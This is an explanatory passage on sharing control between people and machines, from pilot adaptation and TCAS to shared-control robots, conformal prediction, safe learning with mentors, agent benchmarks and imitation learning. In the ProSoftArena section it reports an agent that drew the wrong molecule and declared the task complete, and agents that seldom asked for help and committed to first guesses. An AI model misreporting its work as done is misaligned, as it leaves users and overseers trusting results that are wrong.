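Someone already in control can also face a sudden change, for example when a fault alters how an aircraft responds to the stick. Van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, tested this in a flight simulator in Delft. Six students with experience of such tasks tried to keep the nose of a simulated aircraft on a moving target. Between 33 and 45 seconds into each run, the stick changed from setting roughly the speed of the nose's movement to setting its acceleration. Acceleration is harder to control because the person has to respond to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size.

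The students pressed a button when they noticed the change. The median time was 6.6 seconds, but a few presses came more than 40 seconds late. Even then, the aircraft did not go out of control, so the students must have adapted without realising it. Recordings of their steering support this, because their response to how fast the error was changing reached its new level 7 to 8 seconds after the change on average, whether they pressed the button early or late. This estimate averages the steering over three seconds at a time, so it can't date the adaptation exactly. Earlier research that van Ham cites put full adaptation at two to five seconds.

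An early British report on aircraft control had anticipated the result, warning that a pilot moved to a different machine would "subconsciously, if not intentionally, change his methods to suit the new conditions". McRuer and Krendel quote this warning in their monograph on pilot models for AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group, as the main difficulty in predicting what pilots will do. They add that adapting takes concentration and leaves the pilot less able to cope with anything else unexpected.

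People steering a machine react within about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds (the range van Ham estimated for the six students) but need several seconds to adapt when the machine's behavior changes. The students knew that a change was coming in every run, so a pilot who is not expecting a fault would probably take longer.

### Collision avoidance

In some emergencies a person has no time to respond. A fighter pilot may pass out in a hard turn, or may not realise that the aircraft is diving. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. The system repeatedly calculates the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

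Besides working when the pilot is unconscious, an automatic recovery system can wait until the last moment to act, so it interferes much less often than a warning system. Suppose an aircraft is losing 200 metres of height a second and the pilot needs two seconds to react to a warning. The warning has to come 400 metres higher than an automatic recovery would, so it would also go off during many low passes that the pilot intended. Pilots who hear many false warnings may start to ignore them.

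The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This count has no control group and is based on investigators' judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. That judgement seems fairly reliable when the pilot was unconscious.

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, shows what can happen when a person and an automatic system give conflicting instructions. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS,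 so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

| | Boeing descends (follows TCAS) | Boeing stays level (no TCAS instruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs (follows TCAS) | Aircraft separate | |
| Tupolev descends (follows controller) | Collision | Aircraft probably separate |

Either the controller's plan or the one from TCAS would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions, and TCAS did not take his instructions into account. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicts a controller. For the rule to work, both crews must follow the same source, but TCAS need not be right more often than controllers.

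### Shared control

With TCAS, one instruction has to win. When the action is a continuous movement, the system can combine the two. In shared control, the command that reaches the machine is often a weighted average:

*u* = α*u*ₕ + (1 − α)*u*ₐ

Here *u*ₕ is the person's input, *u*ₐ is the automatic controller's input, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's input. The person has full manual control when α = 1 and none when α = 0.

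Suppose a person steers an arm towards a mug at 10 cm a second, with 2 cm a second of sideways drift from an unsteady hand. The controller commands the same forward speed with no drift. With α = 0.3, the arm moves forward at 10 cm a second and drifts sideways at only 0.6. The person chooses the mug, and the controller removes most of the error in reaching it. The controller can also respond much faster than the person to a slip or a bump, for the reasons in the phase margin formula.

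The weight can change during operation. Hulin and colleagues describe a system that measures the noise in its sensor readings, gives the operator more authority as the readings get worse, and gradually takes it back as they improve. This makes sense if the operator has a better view than the sensors. It also avoids an abrupt takeover, although the operator still has to pay attention when the weight changes.

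### Trials with assistive robots

People who cannot move their arms can sometimes control a robot with their eyes or with EEG, brain signals picked up by electrodes on the scalp. These signals are noisy, so such robots are a good test of how much a machine should do by itself.

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, tested 15 pairs of healthy adults, each of whom directed a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to serve both members the right food and drink. They did this three times, in random order:

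- In assisted teleoperation, users drove the robot with their gaze, looked at an object to select it, and imagined a hand movement to choose what to do with it.
- In shared autonomy, they looked at a destination such as the cupboard and the robot drove there by itself. They selected objects and actions as before.
- In full automation, they chose a meal and a drink by imagining hand movements, and the robot did everything else.

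In all three conditions, users could cancel a wrong selection by clenching their jaw.

| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs who ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent on user input | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Shared autonomy and full automation both did far better than assisted teleoperation. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be chance.

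Since a trial failed only if time ran out or a wrong item arrived, all five failures under full automation must have been wrong items. The weak point was the EEG rather than the robots' handling of objects, as 84% of their attempts to pick up or place something succeeded under full automation, compared with 76% under shared autonomy. In testing, the EEG identified the imagined movement only 59% of the time, when guessing between two options would give 50%. A pair had to make four choices, and at 59% each they would get all four right only 12% of the time. The actual 67% success rate suggests that the jaw clench prevented many failures, though the live system may also have read the EEG better, because it acted only after three matching readings in a row.

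Under shared autonomy, users selected objects with the more reliable eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if full automation had used the eye tracker too. The trial is therefore better evidence about how a person should tell a robot what they want than about how much control they should keep afterwards.

Its "full automation" is also not strictly full autonomy, because the person still chose the meal and could cancel a choice. The robot had no way to know what they were supposed to eat, so in this task a person has to supply the goal. The open question is whether they should do anything more.

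Two smaller studies blended human and software input continuously. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) let users set an arm's direction with their gaze and its speed with their brain signals, while software helped it avoid two obstacles. Users failed less often and spent less time and effort with this assistance than without it. All the users were able-bodied, and the robot did the final grasp by itself either way.

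Veselic, Zito and Farina (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction With Robust Prediction of Movement Intention Surpasses Manual Control*, had six young adults use a mouse to guide a simulated arm to one of several grasping positions. The controller estimated which position they were aiming for and blended in a correction, with a weight of α = 0.5 on the user's input. Users finished closer to their target than they did under manual control. In earlier simulations with a constant input in place of a person, accuracy on the longest paths was best at α = 0.1, the lowest weight tried. But the simulations measured the distance to the *nearest* grasping position, whichever it was, so a controller that mostly ignores the person can score well on this measure and still pick up the wrong object.

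#### What a comparison with manual control leaves open

Most of these trials compare shared control with manual control, which is easier to outperform than full autonomy when the interface is noisy or the person's hand is unsteady. They can show augmentation but not synergy, because they have no condition in which the user states the goal once through the same interface and the robot does the rest.

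The kitchen trial comes closest to this, but its third condition changed the interface as well as the level of automation. No trial has yet separated the two, so much of the success of shared control may come from the automatic part, with the person's steering adding little after they choose the target. Steering may add a lot, though, when the task involves something the robot cannot see or was not trained for. The trials used tidy scenes with known objects, so they would tend to miss this benefit.

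In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings describes a small experiment with an army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions but could slow the operator down when something unexpected happened, such as a simulated accident. It was still no worse than manual control. The experiment doesn't show how a drone without an operator would have performed.

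### Wrong guesses and conflict

A shared controller usually has to infer what the person wants before it can help. Suppose the person steers the arm left towards a blue mug at 10 cm a second, but the controller wrongly predicts that they want the red mug on the right and steers right at the same speed. With a weight of α = 0.3 on the person's command, the arm moves right at 4 cm a second, and the person would have to steer left at more than 23 cm a second to move it left. With α = 0.5 the arm stops, and with α = 0.7 it moves left at only 4 cm a second.

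The person may not know why the arm is resisting, and the natural response is to push harder. If the controller then corrects its guess, both inputs point the same way and the arm may lurch to the left. A good system therefore has to update its guess quickly when the person pushes against it, but not so quickly that it treats every wobble of the hand as a new goal. Veselic and colleagues handled this by having the controller switch targets only after two consecutive readings pointed to the new one. They also had participants change targets halfway through some trials to test whether the controller could recover.

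The controller can also show the person its guess. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues tested this with 25 people who used a joystick to shelve groceries and sort recycling with a robot arm. The more confident the robot was in its guess, the more weight its input had in the blend. In some conditions, a screen marked the object the robot had settled on, or a voice named it. In others, people saw or heard the robot's confidence in several objects.

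With any of these four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's real target more of the time and changed less often during a trial. The researchers treat a change of guess as a sign of corrective input, since the guess depends on the joystick. The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly on either measure, so the benefit seems to come from knowing the robot's current guess. Participants did not always want the extra detail. On the simpler shelving task, 52% preferred to see all the confidence scores, but on the more cluttered sorting task only 16% did, and 48% preferred a single box around the robot's best guess.

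Few people preferred to work without feedback. For shelving, 4% preferred manual control and 8% preferred shared control without feedback. For sorting, the figures were 8% and 4%. These preferences and the agreement between guess and target are useful measures of how well people and robots coordinate, but they do not show whether people finished faster or made fewer mistakes. The study also had no autonomous condition, even though the experimenters had fixed the sorting order in advance and could have given it to a robot.

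#### The sense of control

People may also dislike a robot that does too much, even if it does the job well. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions the sense of agency. Zeng and colleagues cite user studies in which people reported frustration when it was obvious that the system was in control. Douglas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Collier, Narayan and Admoni, in which more robotic assistance made people more successful and efficient but reduced their sense of control.

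Their own trial gives weaker support. Participants rated positive control highest in shared autonomy and lowest in full automation, but the difference between these two was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Ratings of helplessness did not differ. Most participants preferred full automation for routine tasks because it was less work, although some wanted to be able to step in.

These participants could get a drink without the robot. Someone who depends on it for every meal might care much more about being in control, or more about not taking seven minutes to get a glass of wine. Only trials with disabled users can settle this, and those users may disagree with each other.

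### Waiting time and total time

A person nearly always adds time to the step they are involved in. They can still shorten the whole task if they prevent enough work from going wrong. Let *w* be the time the machine spends waiting for an answer, and *s* the machine time that the answer saves even when nothing would have gone wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the machine would make a mistake by itself, *h* the chance that the answer prevents it, and *R* the time it takes to notice the mistake and redo the work. Asking shortens the task on average if

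*w* < *s* + *qhR*

Suppose an AI agent writing a report from a client's files uses the wrong year's figures a quarter of the time, and each mistake takes 40 minutes to notice and fix. Asking which year to use prevents 80% of these mistakes and saves 2 minutes of searching. Asking therefore saves an average of 2 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 40 = 10 minutes, so it is worthwhile if the wait for an answer is shorter than that.

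| Arrangement | Waiting | Machine's run | Average rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not ask | 0 min | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min |
| Client answers after 3 minutes | 3 min | 28 min | 2 min | 33 min |
| Client answers after 45 minutes | 45 min | 28 min | 2 min | 75 min |
| Client answers after 15 minutes while the agent works on other parts | 0 min | 28 min | 2 min | 30 min |

The same question can save 7 minutes or waste 35, depending on how quickly the client answers. In the last row, the agent asks early and has enough other work to fill the wait, so it loses no time if the answer is slow.

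When the machine asks also matters. If the client checks only the finished report, the 30 minutes have already passed, and the check saves only the time it would otherwise have taken to notice the mistake. If that is 10 of the 40 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.25 × 0.8 × 10, or 2 minutes. An approval step at the end of a long job therefore saves much less time than a question at the beginning, although it may still be worth having if a wrong report would do harm.

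In the kitchen trial, by contrast, shared autonomy took 274 seconds longer than full automation and had a failure rate 13 percentage points lower. It would save time overall only if each failure took more than about 34 minutes (274/0.133 seconds) to put right, and fetching a different drink takes far less. Users' own input accounted for less than half of the extra time. Much of the rest probably arose because the steps depended on each other. Each robot could fetch only food or only drinks, so under shared autonomy one user had to ask for the other's robot and wait for their partner to accept.

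## Who should start the exchange: machine requests or human interruptions

An agent writing a report from a client's files can ask which year's figures to use only if it notices that the files contain two sets. The client will not raise the question, because they don't know what the agent has found. If the agent pastes a number into the wrong column, it may never notice, but a client watching the screen could see the error at once.

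A machine that has to start the exchange needs a rule for when to ask, whereas a person who has to start it must watch the machine, which takes time even when nothing goes wrong.

### How a machine decides to ask

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the machine requests help whenever its estimated chance of being right falls below a fixed number, say 80%. The ask-or-act calculation can be used to set this threshold. But the rule doesn't account for whether the person would do better on that case.

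A deferral rule sends each case to the machine or a person, whichever is more likely to be right. Developers train it on past cases for which they know whether the machine was right and whether a person was right. Suppose the warehouse arm is 70% sure of its reading of a smeared label, and workers who look at the same picture read such labels correctly 60% of the time. The arm is also 90% sure that a dented box may ship, but workers, who know the shipping policy, are right about that 99% of the time. If the arm asked for help whenever it was less than 80% sure, it would ask about the label and not the box. A good deferral rule would have it ask about the box instead. Training such a rule is difficult because someone has to record people's answers on many cases, including those the machine got right.

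A failure detector checks for signs that something has already gone wrong, such as a drop in vacuum pressure or the same click repeated five times. It helps only if the machine can measure a sign of the failure while there is still time to fix the problem. Engineers also use these detectors during training to choose moments for people to correct.

Many agents built on language models have none of these rules. The developer gives the model a tool for contacting the user and lets the model decide when to use it.

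### Conformal prediction, step by step

An 80% threshold relies on the model's confidence scores matching how often it is right. Conformal prediction does not need that assumption. It sets the threshold using past cases so that the machine misses the right answer at most a chosen share of the time.

Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model lists several possible next steps and gives each one a probability. If only one step passes the threshold, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. With invented numbers, the procedure is as follows:

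1. Collect past cases in which the right step is known. In nine such cases, the model gave the right step probabilities of 95%, 91%, 88%, 82%, 74%, 66%, 55%, 38% and 12%.
2. Choose how often the robot may miss the right step, for example 20% of the time.
3. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the share of right steps to keep, and round up. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Take the eighth-highest probability on the list, 38%, as the threshold.
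5. In a new case, keep every step that the model gives at least 38%.

The guarantee holds if the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones. The new case's right step is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten probabilities are ranked from highest to lowest. The robot drops the right step only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten.

The table shows what the robot does in four new cases where the plastic bowl is always the right one. For a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the ninth probability on the list, 12%.

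| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other steps | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4% | 3% | Acts | Acts |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | Acts | Asks |
| 48% | 44% | 8% | Asks | Asks |
| 6% | 90% | 4% | Heats the metal bowl | Heats the metal bowl |

Setting a lower miss rate makes the machine ask more questions, and it still doesn't catch the confident mistake in the last row, which is one of the misses the guarantee allows. With nine past cases, the method cannot guarantee a 5% miss rate, because step 3 would require the tenth probability on a list of nine. It would need at least 19 cases.

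KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person picks the right step when asked. It covers the plan but not its physical execution, such as whether the arm grips the bowl. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, using the step where the model was least sure of the right option.

The miss rate is an average over all cases, so a robot with a 20% miss rate could miss the right step in 10 of 90 familiar situations and in all of 10 unfamiliar ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of questions, since a useless model can meet it by always asking. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the guarantee. It gave the language model examples of safe plans that people had chosen, with reasons, before the model scored the options, and combined this with conformal prediction.

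#### Why the guarantee weakens in new conditions

The counting argument holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen where 30% of requests involve objects unlike any in the nine cases, and the right step scores below 38% in all of those requests. The robot now misses the right step in 0.7 × 20% + 30% = 44% of cases, and the threshold stays at 38% because the procedure does not detect the change.

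Some of these misses still lead the robot to ask for help, because no step may pass the threshold when the model spreads its probabilities evenly. But if the model is confident in a wrong step, the robot acts on it. So the method protects least against confident errors under distribution shift, when a person's help is most valuable.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold as the machine works. Each miss lowers the threshold, so that more options pass, and each success raises it a little. This keeps the long-run miss rate close to the target even if conditions change. However, the machine has to learn the right answer after every case. A robot learns it when it asks, but when it acts alone, it may not find out that it chose the wrong bowl until the bowl sparks. One remedy is for the machine to ask occasionally even when it is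 sure.

### Questions when mistakes cannot be undone

A fixed miss rate may be acceptable for a kitchen robot that fetches the wrong mug, but a robot surgeon with a 5% miss rate would keep harming people for as long as it was in use. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a machine that has to keep its total chance of ever causing irreparable harm low while it is still learning. It cannot learn by trial and error, because a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

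The theory assumes that the mentor answers every question immediately and follows one fixed rule that never changes with mood or fatigue. The mentor may be imperfect, but the theory compares the machine only with the mentor, so a machine with a careless mentor can pass the test and still be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use a machine in applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

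They also assume that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe in the present one, with the extra danger at most proportional to the difference between the situations. They call this local generalization. This assumption fails for the warehouse box from a recalled batch, which looks like thousands that were safe to pick, unless the machine's description of the box includes the recall.

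#### How many questions are enough

Even with these assumptions, a machine that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof represents situations as points on a line divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

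If a machine has asked about only a few of 10,000 sections, it has to guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong. If a wrong guess causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000, which fits the assumption, the risk is one in 80,000 per step. Over a million steps, the machine has about four chances in a million of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Asking once in every section would solve the problem here, but the machine can fail in the same way over a longer run in a world with more and smaller sections. Such a world exists whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

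The result is less bleak if the mentor's rule belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works roughly like this:

- The machine keeps a list of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor.
- At each step, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this rule proposes.
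- It asks if the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar situation, and otherwise it acts.
- It also asks at random moments, and it updates the weights only from these random checks.

As the number of steps *T* grows, the machine's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks the mentor a question. The total number of questions grows at most roughly like *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. The table gives the corresponding share of steps with a question, without constants and logarithms, so it shows only the trend.

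| Steps | 1 feature | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 50% | 85% |
| 1 million | 10% | 25% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 13% | 61% |

With ten features, a machine might still ask about most of its steps after a billion steps. This is a worst-case upper limit, and a real machine may need far fewer questions. But a robot that works from camera images has many more than ten features unless its designers can summarise them.

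Most of the questions within this limit are random checks. With one feature and a million steps, the same rough formulas give about 100,000 random checks and 10,000 questions about unfamiliar situations. A machine that asked only about unfamiliar situations would ask far fewer questions, but it could not detect that its rule was wrong in situations it classified as familiar.

#### Being useful as well as safe

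A machine can also avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a machine that must also earn rewards, in an environment where its actions have lasting effects and which is never reset. In the basic example, one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. No machine can safely find out by itself which is which, so it needs prior knowledge or help.

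Some earlier work measures a machine's success against the best it could do from its current situation, so a car that has already crashed counts as doing well. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the machine with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the machine's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question can both shrink to zero, even when it never meets the same situation twice. Earlier results of this kind with a mentor assumed a finite number of situations, so the machine could in principle ask about every one.

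### Takeovers and requests on the same tasks

In the theory, the machine recognises an unfamiliar situation by measuring its distance from past ones. Current software agents mostly have to recognise trouble by themselves. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, includes a small test of how well they do it, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL working in the code editor VSCode. Each model worked in three ways:

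- It worked alone.
- An expert watched and could take over at any time, fix the problem and hand control back.
- The model could request help, and the expert then did what it asked.

| Share of tasks completed | Alone | Expert can take over | Agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easier tasks | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, harder tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, easier tasks | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% |
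| Qwen2.5-VL, harder tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

The two agents seldom asked for help and never did so on the easier tasks, although both failed many of them. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 asked 0.3 times per task and Qwen2.5-VL 0.2 times. An expert was available in both arrangements, so the difference comes mainly from whether the agent or the expert had to notice the trouble.

The samples are tiny. The percentages fit 18 easier and 15 harder tasks. If those counts are right, takeovers raised Qwen2.5-VL from completing one harder task to completing ten, while requests added one task for each model, a gain that could easily be chance. Because the benchmark's designers had removed ambiguous tasks, the expert had no private information to offer, only skill and attention.

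Takeovers also cut Qwen2.5-VL's average number of steps on the harder tasks from 44.6 to 12.5, partly because stuck agents tend to continue until they reach the limit, which was 55 steps for these tasks. The 12.5 average may also leave out the expert's steps.

#### How much of the work the expert did

Takeover looks less impressive when compared with an expert doing the whole task alone. With Qwen2.5-VL on the harder tasks, the expert stepped in about four times per task and worked for 62 seconds, while experts working alone on the benchmark's harder tasks took 83 seconds on average. With GPT-5 on the easier tasks, the expert worked for 16 seconds, compared with about 15 alone. The averages for experts working alone cover all the programs in the benchmark, so the VSCode tasks may differ somewhat. Even so, the 100% success rate probably shows mostly that experts can complete easy tasks.

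The 62 seconds also exclude the time the expert spent watching. In another of the benchmark's tests, Qwen2.5-VL averaged at least 48 minutes on a harder task in Adobe Illustrator, or more than 50 seconds a step. At that pace, 12.5 steps would keep the expert at the screen for 11 minutes to save about 20 seconds of work. This arrangement would be much more worthwhile if the model were faster, the task were longer, or the person could safely look away.

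Requests were rare, but on the harder tasks they took about 40 seconds of the expert's hands-on time for each extra task completed, compared with about 100 seconds for takeovers. That ratio is weak evidence because it rests on one extra task per model. If it held up, agents that asked more often could achieve a good part of the gain without anyone watching.

#### Failures that look like success

Some typical errors in *ProSoftArena* help explain why the agents didn't ask. One model planned to select the polygon tool but clicked the icon next to it. Another successfully inserted a row into a table, then kept inserting rows until it ran out of steps. Qwen2.5-VL drew the wrong structure for the molecule anthracene and stopped, reporting that the task was complete.

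A confidence threshold on the plan would not have caught the wrong click, because the plan was right. A failure detector could catch the repeated rows fairly easily. Catching the wrong molecule requires a person or another program that can check the chemistry. An agent that cannot check its own output will not report this kind of failure, however readily it asks for help.

### When the missing fact is the user's

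An expert watching the agent is less useful when the instructions leave something out, because only the user knows what they want. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with agents that work in desktop programs for design, video, audio and 3D graphics. The benchmark has 386 standard tasks and 152 interactive ones (170 according to an appendix), in which the agent exchanges messages with a user. In 32 of the interactive tasks, the main difficulty is asking for missing information.

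Another AI model, Kimi-K2.5, played the user. It had the user's current goal in its instructions and answered direct questions, so a clear question would have got the answer. The Kimi agents had instructions to ask a precise question whenever the task was ambiguous or lacked details.

The two best agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, nevertheless had their lowest success rates on these 32 tasks. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked and usually committed to their first guess. Agents failed the same way in the VSCode test, but the models here are newer and had a much better reason to ask.

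Comparing the interactive tasks with the standard ones does not show how much the missing information lowered the completion rate. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of the interactive tasks and 31.6% of the standard ones, but the interactive tasks came only from the medium and hard workflows. It completed 40.7% of the medium standard tasks and 9.5% of the hard ones. A better test would give the agent the missing fact at the start and measure how often it succeeded. Results also vary from run to run. On a subset of the interactive tasks, Kimi-K2.6 completed 27.0% in one attempt but 38.8% at least once in six attempts. With 32 tasks, differences of a few points between categories mean little.

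The user also started some exchanges. Both agents did best when the user asked for a specific correction, and worse when the user interrupted partway with a change. Wang and colleagues suggest that a correction needs only a local edit, while an interruption requires the agent to revise its plan while keeping track of what it has already done. The scripted user interrupted after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent was in trouble. A real person would probably choose a better moment, as the expert in VSCode could.

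It is easier to get an agent to ask more often than to get it to ask about the right things. Suppose 20 of 100 jobs are ambiguous. An agent that asks about 80% of the ambiguous jobs and 10% of the clear ones sends 24 questions, of which 16 are useful. If it asks about half of the clear jobs instead, it sends 56 questions, of which the same 16 are useful, and the user may stop reading them carefully.

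### Human callers behind a phone agent

In the benchmarks, the agent could have continued alone if it had known more, but sometimes the obstacle is that the agent is a machine. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Meta had tested human callers as a fallback for its assistant Muse, which can phone American businesses to, for example, book a haircut or ask for a quote (published in The Business Times as *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*). One employee wrote that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI.

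Meta turned on the fallback for half of its employees. Muse could hand a request to a trained contractor, who handled the call. According to an internal post by a Meta vice-president, some tests suggested that human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. Without the AI figure or a definition of success, outsiders cannot tell how large the gain was. But when a business refuses to talk to a machine, a person has to make the call, because neither better confidence estimates nor a hint from the user would help.

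According to Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Google's phone-booking system Duplex could recognise when it was unable to finish a call and signal a human operator. In 2019, about a quarter of its calls started with a person, and 15% of those that started with the AI needed a person to step in, so people took part in roughly 36% of all calls. For new kinds of task, experienced operators supervised Duplex in real time until its quality was good enough. Google relied on the system to request help only after that.

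At Meta, an employee found from a transcript that the contractor negotiating his internet bill had made a racist reference. Other employees warned that private information could accidentally reach call centres. A company spokesperson described the employees' response as overwhelmingly positive, but the vice-president acknowledged that starting the test without proper disclosure had been a mistake, and Meta withdrew the feature for the time being. An employee who asked Muse to phone an internet provider had agreed to let software handle his account details. Handing the call to a contractor changes who sees those details, so the system should ask for his consent before the call.

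## Learning from human corrections

When a contractor phones an internet provider for the assistant Muse, the call settles one customer's bill but does not by itself make Muse better at the next call. If the system records what the contractor did and trains on that correction, it may need less help later. Most measurements of this effect come from robot arms that a person takes over for a few seconds at a time.

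### Why a robot that only copies goes astray

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behaviour cloning. A person does the task several times by remote control, and the robot learns to predict the person's action from what its cameras show. For example, an arm might learn to push a memory card into its slot from recordings in which the person always brings the card in straight. If the arm tilts a card by two degrees, it has no example of how to straighten it, so its next movement is partly a guess and may tilt the card further.

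Errors of this kind can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the robot picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The first mistake happens at any given step with probability at most ε and leads to at most *T* wrong steps, so the average number of wrong steps over the whole task is at most ε*T*². If the robot had the same error rate ε in every situation, including those its own mistakes lead to, it would get only ε*T* steps wrong on average.

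| Error rate ε | Steps *T* | Limit ε*T*² | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Wrong steps at a constant error rate, ε*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the upper bound is 100 wrong steps, which is every step. A robot that never recovers from a mistake averages about 37 wrong steps. This is below the bound because 37% of runs contain no mistake and others go well for a long time before the first one. A constant error rate of 1% would average one wrong step.

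Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the robot on the demonstrations.
2. Let it run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train on all of it again, and repeat.

After a few rounds, the data include tilted cards. The error rate ε is now measured on the situations the robot gets into, so the average number of wrong steps is ε*T*, or 1 in the example. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe this as a reduction from quadratic to linear growth in *T*. The new ε may well be larger than the old one, since the robot's situations are messier than the expert's, but even an error rate of 5% would give only 5 wrong steps in 100 on average.

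The linear result depends on mistakes being repairable. In its general form the limit is *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes every action after it. For a slightly tilted card, *u* is small. If the robot tips over a cup of marbles and nobody can continue the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is ε*T*² again.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that careful copying can also avoid the quadratic growth without any corrections. Its analysis counts the episodes in which the robot departs from the expert, instead of the individual wrong steps. Suppose the robot chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and keeps one that matches all of 200 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert in more than 5% of episodes has less than a 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035%,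 chance of passing this test. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates is such a policy and passes is therefore at most about 3.5%. So with at least 96% probability, the robot departs from the expert in no more than 5% of episodes, however long they are, and averages at most 0.05*T* wrong steps per episode.

This argument assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, because with an inconsistent expert the error shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate. It also assumes that the robot uses one policy for the whole task, since a separate rule for each step would make the number of candidate policies grow with the task's length. The candidates must include the expert's policy, and training must use the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Foster and colleagues add that, without further assumptions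 about the candidates, asking the expert questions during training cannot improve on this result in the worst case.

Real demonstrations often don't meet these conditions, because people vary their movements and no candidate policy matches them exactly. In the pan-flipping task described below, a cloned policy succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200.

### HIL-SERL, step by step

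In DAgger, the expert has to say what they would have done without doing it, which is awkward when the action is a movement. HG-DAgger, a later variant, lets the expert watch the robot, take over when it does badly, and hand control back. The robot then learns to copy what the expert did during the takeovers.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the takeovers differently. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that lead to a reward. It works like this:

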